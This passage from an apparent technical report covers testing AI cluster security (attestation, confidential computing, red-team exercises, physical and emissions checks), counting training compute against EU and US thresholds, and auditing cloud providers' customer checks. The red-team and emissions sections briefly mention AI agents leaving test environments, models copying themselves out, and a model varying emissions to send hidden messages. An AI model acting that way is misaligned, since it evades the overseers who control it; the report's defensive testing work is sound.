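6. If everything is correct, the verifier releases the key that decrypts the weights. Otherwise it withholds the key and raises an alarm.

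A tester should deliberately break each part of this process, and include one case that ought to succeed (the cases are illustrative):

| What the tester does | Correct decision | What a wrong decision reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Starts an approved chip with approved firmware | Release the key | The system blocks legitimate work |
| Sends a recording of yesterday's valid answer | Refuse | The verifier ignores the random number |
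| Starts old firmware with a valid signature and a known flaw | Refuse | The list of approved firmware is out of date |
| Switches on a debugging mode | Refuse | The verifier ignores the chip's settings |
| Uses a genuine chip from outside the cluster | Refuse | The verifier accepts any chip from the manufacturer |
| Uses a chip whose certificate the manufacturer has withdrawn | Refuse | The verifier doesn't check for withdrawn certificates |

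The records of these decisions are strong evidence that the chips started with approved firmware, but they do not show that the firmware is free of flaws or that nobody took control of the chips afterward. Thiergart and colleagues ask for attestation to continue while the chips are in use, with a log that reveals any later changes. The process also depends on the manufacturer protecting its signing keys, because anyone who obtained them could make malicious firmware look genuine.

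ETSI makes secure boot compulsory but mentions remote attestation only as one mechanism that can support it. A customer who wants to check the chips independently should therefore ask for attestation in the contract. Some proposals for locating chips also build on attestation, but the signed answer described here contains no location.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

Attestation alone doesn't stop an administrator from reading the weights once they are in use, but confidential computing is meant to. ETSI describes how to set up the protected area across a server and its accelerator. An administrator requests it, and management software checks the administrator's permission and the available capacity. The server then measures and creates a protected area on its own processor, which sends the accelerator a request to do the same. The accelerator returns its measurements, and the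 server's protected area verifies them. If the security policy requires it, the two sides agree on a key to encrypt the data passing between them. The management software then receives confirmation that the area is ready.

To test confidential computing, the tester loads a long, recognisable pattern in place of the weights. Someone with full control of the server's operating system then searches for the pattern in the accelerator's memory and in the data that passes between the accelerator and the server's processor. The search should continue while the job starts and ends. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to block the server's access before it decrypts anything, and to restore access only after encrypting the results. A mistake in that order might expose the data for only a fraction of a second. The tester should also run the same search with confidential computing off. If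 it doesn't find the pattern then either, the search doesn't work, and the earlier failure to find the pattern is not evidence that the weights are protected.

A system can pass this test and still leak, because an attacker who controls the server could combine several authorised operations that together send out protected data. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products lack a defence against this. They suggest that firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, or that developers could merge operations into larger blocks and verify that these do not leak. It is not yet known whether either approach is practical for ordinary training. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area in the server's processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator too.

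Physical attack is a more serious limit. Researchers have defeated some confidential-computing protections by physically accessing the machines. Chip makers largely say their products are not designed to withstand this. Thiergart and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's documentation, write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Their draft requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, possibly with automatic deletion of secrets, but they do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

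Standards bodies have responded in a more limited way. ETSI requires operators to disable debugging ports and control access through physical interfaces. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing as protection even against data center operators, but their draft doesn't cover the building's physical security. This is a serious gap for the rented cluster, because the GPU cloud's technicians have physical access to the machines. The developer can rely on confidential computing to protect against remote administrators, but needs locks, cameras and inspections to protect against anyone who can open a server.

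### Separating customers who share hardware

When a job ends, its data can stay in the accelerator's memory until something overwrites it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next customer may be able to read what is left. To check for this, a tester needs two customer accounts and the provider's help to assign both the same accelerator, one after the other. The first account fills the memory with a random pattern and ends its job. The second then requests all the accelerator's memory and searches for the pattern before writing anything. The test passes if the search finds no trace of the pattern.

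The tester should repeat this after a crash and after a forced restart, because a cleaning program that runs when a job ends normally may never start. The server's own memory and local drives need the same test. ETSI's list of isolation requirements doesn't include clearing memory, so a contract should require it.

Providers sometimes divide one accelerator among several customers. A tester with two accounts on the same chip checks that neither can read the other's memory or take more than its share of the chip. Information can still leak indirectly, for example if one customer's work slows the other's. To measure this, the tester switches the first account between heavy and light work in a random order, then tries to guess the order using only the second account's speed. In 1,000 guesses between two equally likely options, random guessing gets about 500 right, and it gets more than 540 right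 less than 1% of the time. A score above 540 therefore suggests a leak, though not necessarily one that could reveal a model's weights.

ETSI recommends hardware isolation over software isolation for shared accelerators but does not require it. A developer with a valuable model can avoid much of the risk of sharing by renting whole racks. The memory test is still necessary because other customers may use the racks afterwards.

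### Checking the supply chain

The tests so far assume that the hardware is what the manufacturer designed. A buyer can check the chips' attested identities against the manufacturer's shipping list, which should expose substitutes and missing chips. The SL5 draft adds physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. An inspector compares each sampled board with one known to be genuine and looks for extra parts, different chips or signs of rework.

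This can find a crude counterfeit or an added component, but it would probably miss a small change inside a chip that contains billions of transistors. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture could bypass all its other security features, including those that produce the attestation. They ask chip makers to protect every stage of design and production, so the evidence has to come from records and inspections at the factory. Few buyers have the leverage to demand these. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but private companies can normally access it only through government contracts.

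### Physical intrusion and electromagnetic leakage

The SL5 draft takes its alarm times from the rules for US intelligence facilities. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. Operators cannot keep a running cluster in an approved container, so the 5-minute limit seems right. A tester triggers each sensor without warning, at night and on weekends as well as in office hours, and uses the slowest response as the result. The tester must then compare that time with how long the barriers delay an intruder. If a door delays an intruder for three minutes after the alarm and the guards take five, the intruder has two minutes at the racks before the guards arrive.

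In other tests, one tester follows an employee through an entrance, another poses as a cooling technician with no appointment, and a third tries to leave with a drive. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the most protected areas, so the system should raise an alarm if one of them leaves. The tester should also examine the openings for pipes and cables, because each one can weaken the barrier and a liquid-cooled building has many.

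To test a rack that is shielded against leaking radio signals, a laboratory puts a transmitter inside and compares the signal outside with the signal it measures without the shield. It should do this with the power cables and coolant hoses attached, because every opening can leak. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether reducing the signal by less than the 100 decibels in their draft would be enough.

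In a second test, a program makes the real accelerators alternate between heavy and light work in a secret order, and the tester tries to recover that order using a receiver outside the protected area and a meter on the power line. This also imitates a possible attack from inside, since Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an advanced model might vary its emissions to send messages. Even if the tester fails, a state with better receivers might succeed.

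### Exercises by hired attackers

A system can pass every individual test and still have small weaknesses that an attacker could combine to get in, so organisations also hire a red team of specialists to pursue a goal by any agreed means. For an AI cluster, the goal could be to get a dummy model out of the cluster or to change a test run without setting off an alarm. The red team should not have access to the real weights, so that the exercise does not create a new copy of them. A few managers know about the exercise and can stop it, but the guards and security staff are not told.

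A team hired for six weeks cannot imitate attackers who have years. The developer can partly make up for this by giving the team a head start, such as an employee's password, an administrator's account at the GPU cloud or control of one server. The exercise then tests how far an intruder gets after the first defence has failed.

Some tests should start from an AI model with its normal permissions. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as possible insiders. In 2026, AI agents left isolated test environments. Thiergart and colleagues also consider models that try to copy themselves out, although their first version has no measures specific to this threat.

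The most useful results are the times at which the defenders noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Suppose the team starts sending out the dummy model at the limit of one megabyte per second. The defenders notice after three days and cut the connection after four. By then, about a third of the model (346 gigabytes) has left, so the limit gave them enough time. If they had needed two weeks, the whole model would have left.

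The report should also list everything the team was not allowed to touch. Operators often exclude the management network or the cooling controls because a mistake could stop a training run. This precaution is reasonable, but a failed attack is then no evidence that those systems are secure, and a real attacker would not respect the restriction. The operator can test them separately before customers move in or during planned maintenance.

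## Measuring how much computing was used

The tests described so far examine the condition of a cluster. Some laws depend instead on how much computing a developer did with it. A standard for measuring this must specify which operations to count, how to count them and what evidence to keep.

### Which thresholds apply

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, and classifies it as having "systemic risk". Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their infrastructure. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

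These duties began in August 2025, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the July 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

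In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. According to Ansari, the cluster threshold applied only to sites with networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts those from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act will use the same number from January 2027.

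An EU developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that developers typically know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The first figure a regulator receives is therefore a forecast, and somebody should compare it with the computing used in the finished run.

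### Counting from the model

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Calculating the corrections to the weights takes about four more. This gives

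training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula's result is only about 6% lower.

The formula can greatly overestimate the computing used to train models that use only some of their weights for each token (mixture-of-experts models). Suppose a model has a trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct count is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all the weights would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is 20 times too high. Under a standard, developers should therefore report the number of active weights and provide evidence for it. They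 often treat this number and the size of their training data as trade secrets.

### Counting from the hardware

The second method works for any type of model:

training compute = number of accelerators × peak rate × utilisation × active seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the job achieves. For example, 25,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation, together perform 10^19 operations per second. They reach 10^26 FLOP after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. They pass the EU threshold in less than 12 days, so a developer who realised only on the first day of training that the run would pass the threshold could do so before the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission.

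"Active seconds" excludes time when the job is not running. If the cluster loses 15% of its time to checkpoints and repeated work, as in the earlier example, the same training takes 136 days. Multiplying all 136 days by 40% would overstate the total by about 18%.

Utilisation is harder to establish than the other three numbers. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models, which alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of three. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 10^23 FLOP. The result would be 4.3 × 10^22 at 20% and 1.3 × 10^23 at 60%, so the same model could fall on either side of the Commission's threshold for general-purpose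 models.

Measuring utilisation is better than assuming it, but the measurement can mislead in two ways. Monitoring software often shows a figure called "GPU utilisation" that records only how much of the time the chip was doing anything. It can be close to 100% while the chip achieves 40% of its peak, which would inflate the count 2.5 times. Engineers can calculate a more useful figure from the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, but they convert tokens into operations with the same factor of six as in the first method. If a developer calculates utilisation this way from its own figures for the model and data, the two methods will agree even if those figures are false.

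### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models whose developers had published enough details. They also cite earlier work that found gaps of up to a factor of two. The Commission lets developers choose either method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%, a smaller margin than the average 40% difference between the methods.

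The margin of error matters most for estimates just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be within the permitted error and still have used 1.04 × 10^25. With the largest permitted error, the true figure is below the threshold only if the reported one is below about 7.7 × 10^24. A testing standard could require a more exact count for any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

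Erben and colleagues sensibly want developers to report both counts, but some of their other advice would make under-reporting easier. They suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten between the counts as evidence of non-compliance, but that is as large as the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. They also recommend combining the counts with a harmonic mean, which leans towards the lower number. If one method gives 0.8 × 10^25 and the other 1.3 × 10^25, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, so the EU's presumption would not apply to the model.

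### Number formats and sparse arithmetic

An accelerator that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second but did not specify a number format, so a cluster could reach it with 100,000 of these chips if measured at 16 bits, or 50,000 if measured at 8 bits.

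Sparse arithmetic can double a chip's advertised peak rate again. Some chips can skip half of the multiplications if the developer sets half of the weights to zero in a regular pattern. With both doublings, the 25,000 accelerators in the example would reach 10^20 operations per second with no change to the hardware. Erben and colleagues count only operations on nonzero weights, so a count of training compute should leave out the skipped multiplications.

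For training compute, the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief*, arguing that a model's abilities depend mainly on the number of operations. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training may therefore reach a threshold in half the time on the same chips. The hardware method has to use the peak rate for the format the job used. If a job mixes formats that can't be separated, Erben and colleagues suggest using the rate for the shortest one, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to miss a large run.

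Counting all operations equally is awkward for experimental models with one-bit weights, which replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six could fall to about 0.16 for these models. But they derive that number from the energy the chips save, not from the number of operations, so it doesn't fit their own rule that all operations count equally. A standard would have to choose between counting operations equally and weighting them by energy use, since the choice changes the result by a factor of almost 40.

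### Which operations count

Training a model involves a lot of work that leaves no direct trace in its weights. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum has a shorter list of rules and agrees with the Commission on several points.

| Work | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
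| Experiments and abandoned versions | Leave out research that only teaches people something | Leave out abandoned versions |
| Generating synthetic data | Include, unless the data is public | No rule |
| Training a larger "teacher" model for distillation | Leave out | No rule |
| Combining several trained models | Include the training of each | Include all if they are then trained together |
| Permitted inaccuracy | 30% of the estimate | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5% |

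Neither guide directly covers training steps that a cluster repeats after a failure. The lost steps don't affect the final weights, so it seems reasonable to exclude them, as with abandoned versions. The model-based formula excludes them automatically because it counts each token once, but the hardware method includes the repeated work unless someone subtracts it. Repeating calculations to save memory causes a larger difference. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per weight and token instead of six. If they recorded 1.2 × 10^25 operations, only 9 × 10^24 would count.

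Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. The Commission counts the computing used to generate it, even for samples the developer throws away. Erben and colleagues would leave this computing out because anyone can reuse such data for other models, and auditors can't easily tell which model produced it. They concede that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

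For reinforcement learning, Erben and colleagues count the computing used both to generate the trial answers and to learn from them, since the answers depend on the model's current state. The table shows an illustrative model with 100 billion active weights. Generating a token takes two operations per weight, and learning from it takes six. For simplicity, a second model of the same size generates the synthetic data.

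| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 13 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating 4 trillion tokens of trial answers | 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Learning from 1 trillion of those tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 10.2 × 10^24 |

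The total of 1.02 × 10^25 is just above the EU threshold of 10^25. Without the synthetic data, it is 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The developer could apparently also get below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data, because the Commission doesn't count the computing used to generate public data. If the developer bought the data from a company that keeps its model secret, it may not know the number of active weights or the hardware hours, in which case it can't use either method properly.

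### When another company changes the model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could therefore add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put a new model above the EU threshold, and stay under the one-third limit.

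A company that modifies a model may not know how much computing the original took. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, for models with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example, a company that can't find out the original figure faces a limit six times stricter than one that can. Companies therefore have a reason to ask the original developer for the figure, and testers have a reason to request it in writing. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission can still look at what the changes did to the model.

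### Logs, bills, chip counters and power meters

| Evidence | What it records | Known error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Tokens processed, chips used and running time | Factor of 1.4 on average between the two counting methods | The developer controls the logs |
| Cloud bills | Type and number of accelerators, and hours rented | Factor of three if utilisation is unknown | They omit the developer's own chips and other providers |
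| Chip counters | Operations and data traffic inside each chip | No published figure for a whole training run | They include operations that the rules leave out |
| Power meters | Electricity used | No published rate of false alarms | They don't show what the chips calculated |

Logs are the most detailed source, but they can be unwieldy. In a system of 100,000 accelerators, hardware fails so often that the set of working chips keeps changing. Erben and colleagues recommend accepting averages instead of a log for every chip. A tester could still choose a few chips after the run and ask for their complete logs.

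Cloud companies already keep billing data, which is harder for the developer to change. The bill for the 116-day run would list about 69 million accelerator-hours, which corresponds to between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% to 60% utilisation. The bill alone is therefore good evidence that the run could exceed the EU threshold, but it can't show whether the run exceeded California's. If the developer rented from several companies, someone would also have to add up the bills. The audits of cloud capacity that Avellar and Grunewald rate as moderately effective could help with this.

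NVIDIA's H100 chips already contain counters for arithmetic operations, memory access and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest way to measure compute on the chip itself, but the weakest against a dishonest operator, because they are meant for finding faults and are accessible through the firmware. Tamper-resistant meters would need new hardware. Even a counter that nobody has tampered with can give a misleading total, because it includes recalculations done to save memory and would include the unneeded calculations that Meta runs to smooth its power demand.

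Power meter readings are the hardest to reconcile with a count of operations. If each of the 25,000 accelerators uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 35 megawatts and uses about 97 gigawatt-hours over the run. Even a perfectly accurate meter would not show whether the chips performed 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or nearly twice as many in 8-bit.

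Power data is more useful for detecting that a large run took place. Ansari cites BLOOM, a 2022 language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. That averages 150 kilowatts, less than two of today's AI racks draw. Climate simulations can also produce steady high demand, and Ansari found no study of how often power data alone would lead to a false accusation. Software that combines power data with network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

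### Checking one reported figure

The sources are more useful together. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained on the rented cluster of 20,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (the case is illustrative). A tester could check the report like this:

1. The GPU cloud's bill shows that the developer rented the whole cluster for 14 days. At the peak rate, the chips could have done 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so the report implies an average utilisation of 33%. That is within the normal range.
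2. The tester counts the active weights in a checkpoint and runs the original training code on the cluster for an hour. The number of tokens processed per second gives a utilisation of 45%.
3. At 45% for all 14 days, the total would be 1.09 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.
4. To defend its figure, the developer has to show that the job was active for only about 74% of the rented time. The tester compares its logs with the GPU cloud's records of failures and network traffic.

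The second step is important because the tester measures the speed instead of taking it from the developer. This step also requires access to the weights and code, which developers protect closely, so the test should take place inside the security boundary. If the records show that the chips were busy for the missing 26% of the time, the developer must show what else the chips were doing.

### Whether the thresholds track what models can do

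An exact count of training compute is of limited use if it is a poor guide to the model's capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU drafted its AI law, the main training run accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more compute consistently produced more capable models. Epoch AI argues that the link between compute and capability has weakened because developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training. Existing rules often leave out the compute these methods use.

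Distillation is probably the hardest case for the EU's rule. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model, so a small model distilled from a very large one can stay far below 10^25 FLOP. Final adjustments that use little compute can also improve a model. Erben and colleagues describe a version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model whose final adjustment used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. It raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is small, but other such adjustments could improve a particular dangerous ability much more.

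The researcher Sara Hooker made a broader criticism in 2024. According to Erben and colleagues' summary, she argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that nobody has given a clear scientific reason for thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26, and that the rules leave too many technical questions open.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the thresholds as a first filter. They argue that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and that the results should determine which safety measures are appropriate. They also say regulators should update the thresholds and add other metrics. The EU's law partly follows this approach. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

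The case for using compute as a filter is fairly strong because developers can estimate it before a model exists, but can test the model's abilities only afterward. A filter also has to exempt most models, however. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

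This would change the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to select the newest and largest models for examination first should rise with the size of training runs. A higher threshold suits the second aim better and keeps the workload manageable, but the Commission would then have to catch more of the dangerous models by using its power to designate models individually. That power helps only if someone has tested a smaller model and noticed what it can do.

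## Testing a cloud provider and its checks on customers

A developer who rents a cluster can run only some of the tests described so far, because other companies own the building and the servers. The developer depends on evidence from its suppliers for the rest. Governments may come to depend on the same suppliers, since a cloud provider knows who its customers are and how much computing they use. A tester may therefore have to examine both the provider's service and its checks on customers.

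### Who answers for each layer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how cloud providers and their customers usually divide responsibility for security. The provider guards the premises, updates firmware, isolates customers from one another in the cloud, disposes of old hardware and runs the firewalls. The customer protects its own data, trains its staff and decides who may use its accounts. If the provider leases its space, the landlord takes on some of the provider's duties.

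| Layer | Who answers for it | What the developer can test | What it has to take on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling, guards | Landlord | Very little beyond a visit | Commissioning records, certificates, guards' logs |
| Servers, firmware, networks | GPU cloud | Attestation, and attempts to break out of its own servers | Update records, staff vetting, disposal of old drives |
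| Operating system | GPU cloud or developer, depending on the contract | Everything, if it installs the system itself | Update records, if it does not |
| Model, data, user accounts | Developer | Everything | Nothing |

The operating system needs the most attention in the contract. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines, and are responsible for all the software on them. In other rentals, the provider runs a layer of software beneath the customer's operating system and may also manage updates. If the contract is vague, each company may assume the other is installing security updates on the 5,000 servers.

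The GPU cloud and the landlord depend on each other's records in the same way, since neither can freely inspect the other's equipment.

A developer can check some of its suppliers' promises with small tests. For example, it could pick ten serial numbers from the GPU cloud's list of failed drives and ask for the record of each drive's destruction. Even if the provider could produce only nine of the records, the developer would learn more than it would from a written policy on disposal.

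Heim and colleagues think a careful customer of a careful provider is probably safe from opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from state-backed hackers. That is roughly SL2 on RAND's scale, so a developer who needs SL3 has to negotiate for stronger protection than the provider normally offers.

### Three parties with different secrets

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma", which arises, for example, when a hospital sends patient records to a model that a developer owns and a GPU cloud provider runs. The hospital doesn't want either company to read the records. The developer doesn't want the cloud provider to copy the model's weights, or the hospital to train an imitation on its answers. The cloud provider worries that either of the other two could run harmful software on its machines, and would like to inspect what they run.

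Confidential computing solves part of the problem by preventing the GPU cloud from reading the hospital's records or the developer's weights. The hospital can also demand attestation before it sends anything. But attestation only proves which software is running, and the hospital also needs to know that this software doesn't store its records. The developer is unlikely to publish the code, so someone whom both the hospital and the developer trust would have to read it and confirm that its fingerprint matches the one in the attestation.

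The GPU cloud provider benefits less from this arrangement because it can't see what its machines are computing. It still knows how many accelerators a job uses, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. Any customer check that a government wants it to make has to rely mostly on that information.

### What the usual reports and certificates examine

Few providers let every customer inspect them. They hire an assessor and show customers the result instead.

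| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls for security and, if the provider chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and correct processing | An auditor's report, on the design of the controls at one date (Type 1) or on how they worked over a period of months (Type 2) |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing its information security risks | A certificate with a stated scope |
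| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets a selection of SP 800-53 controls, which is larger for more sensitive data | Authorisation for use by US federal agencies |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls for AI services, including customer separation, logging and suppliers | Findings against a published list of controls |

SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP apply to cloud services of all kinds, so an assessor can complete any of these assessments without trying to load altered firmware on an accelerator. The AI Controls Matrix, from an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, is specific to AI. But the association's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) consist mostly of instructions to examine policies and procedures.

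One control, for instance, requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The auditor checks how the provider identifies the standards that apply to it, whether it keeps a list of them, whether senior managers oversee the assessors' independence, and whether the assessment plan is annual and takes account of earlier assessments. An auditor could complete all four steps without reading the latest assessment. Under a separate control, however, the auditor does follow up a sample of corrective actions.

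Some other steps are closer to tests. The auditor tries the interfaces customers use to start services, to check whether they require proper authentication and limit the number of requests, and asks for records of disaster recovery tests. The guidelines don't specify how quickly a service must recover, so the auditor has to decide what is fast enough. Several controls concern malicious prompts and unsafe answers. These matter for a provider that offers finished models but hardly apply to one that rents out bare servers.

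### A clean report that leaves out a subcontractor

A SOC 2 report can exclude a subcontractor's controls using the carve-out method. The auditor names the subcontractor's service and states which controls the provider expects it to operate, but doesn't test them. The method is legitimate, though a reader who skips to the auditor's opinion may miss the exclusion.

Suppose the developer wants to know who can physically reach its rented racks (the case is illustrative):

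1. The GPU cloud's Type 2 report covers January to December 2025. The auditor checked 25 employees with access to the racks and found an approval for each. The report excludes the landlord.
2. The developer asks for the landlord's report. It covers the same building, but only until the end of September, and it excludes the company that maintains the cooling system.
3. The maintenance company has no report. Its technicians work on the pipes between the racks.
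4. The developer asks for the door system's list of everyone whose badge opened the hall on 1 December. It has 140 names, of whom 60 work for the GPU cloud, 50 for the landlord and 30 for the maintenance company.

Both reports are clean, yet 21% of the people with physical access to the racks worked for a company that no auditor had examined. No report covered the landlord's 50 employees on that date either. The badge list was the only evidence based on who could reach the racks rather than on a company's description of itself. It helps to start with such a list and then check which report covers each person on it.

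Other schemes can have the same gap. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may cover the GPU cloud's head office and software but not the leased data hall, and a FedRAMP authorisation covers only what is inside the boundary that the provider and its assessor drew.

### Four roles for providers in regulation

Heim and colleagues want governments to use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. They give providers four roles:

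- Securing: the provider protects models and data from theft.
- Record keeping: it stores information on who used which hardware and for how long.
- Verifying: it compares that information with what customers have declared.
- Enforcing: it restricts or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules.

A provider can take on one of these roles without the others. For example, it could keep records for years and hand them over only if a court orders it to. It could also suspend a customer because of information from the police, without having found anything itself. The proposal covers only customers with enough computing power to develop or deploy the most advanced models, and Heim and colleagues say it is not yet a finished policy.

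They judge what is feasible from providers' privacy policies and from interviews with six commercial providers. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Do providers already have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, place of log-in | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of accelerators, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
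| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each accelerator's cores and memory | Some do | Yes, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Providers normally can't inspect it |

Providers therefore have reliable records of how much computing somebody used, and much weaker records of who that was.

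### Checking the customer files

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who both also worked on *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for the largest users of computing. In Ansari's summary, a provider would identify the customer's owners and key people and find out what it wants the computing for. The provider would also count the customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For the riskiest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest copying banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners.

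Avellar and Grunewald propose checks for chip exporters, but most would suit a cloud provider too. They say the file on a customer should contain its registration number, ownership structure, directors, intended use and sites, and the results of screening against government lists of restricted companies and people.

Suppose a GPU cloud has 400 customers, and 12 of them use enough computing to need close checks. A tester could proceed like this (the numbers are illustrative):

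1. Read all 12 large customers' files and a random 60 of the other 388. If 5% of the smaller customers' files had a serious fault, a sample of 60 would have less than a 5% chance of missing them all.
2. Look up each company in the official register instead of relying on the copy in the file. Heim and colleagues note that websites already claim to produce plausible fake identity documents with AI.
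3. Trace the ownership to the people at the end of the chain. If Gamma owns 70% of Beta, and Beta owns 60% of the customer, multiplication gives Gamma a stake of 42%. That looks like a minority, but Gamma controls Beta and, through it, the customer.
4. Screen all the names again, using today's lists.
5. Compare the declared business with the computing. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of accelerators should have a good explanation.

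Avellar and Grunewald consider it a weak check to compare a customer's business with its cloud use, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business fits. They rate KYC checks as medium. Automated screening will also miss a hidden owner who is not in the databases it uses.

A provider's files show only how it treated real customers, most of whom have nothing to hide. With the managers' permission, a tester can also submit ten invented applications, five of them harmless and five that trace back through two or three companies to a name on a restricted list. The staff should accept all the harmless ones and stop the rest. The tester should also read the sales team's instructions for signs of "self-blinding", such as telling staff to discourage customers from discussing what they plan to do. US guidance for exporters forbids this practice, and a cloud provider could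 do it too.

A cloud provider keeps its chips and can check a customer again every month, whereas an exporter loses control of a chip when it ships it. The provider should repeat its checks when a customer changes owners or suddenly rents much more computing power, since its customer records may be out of date within months.

### Recomputing a customer's total

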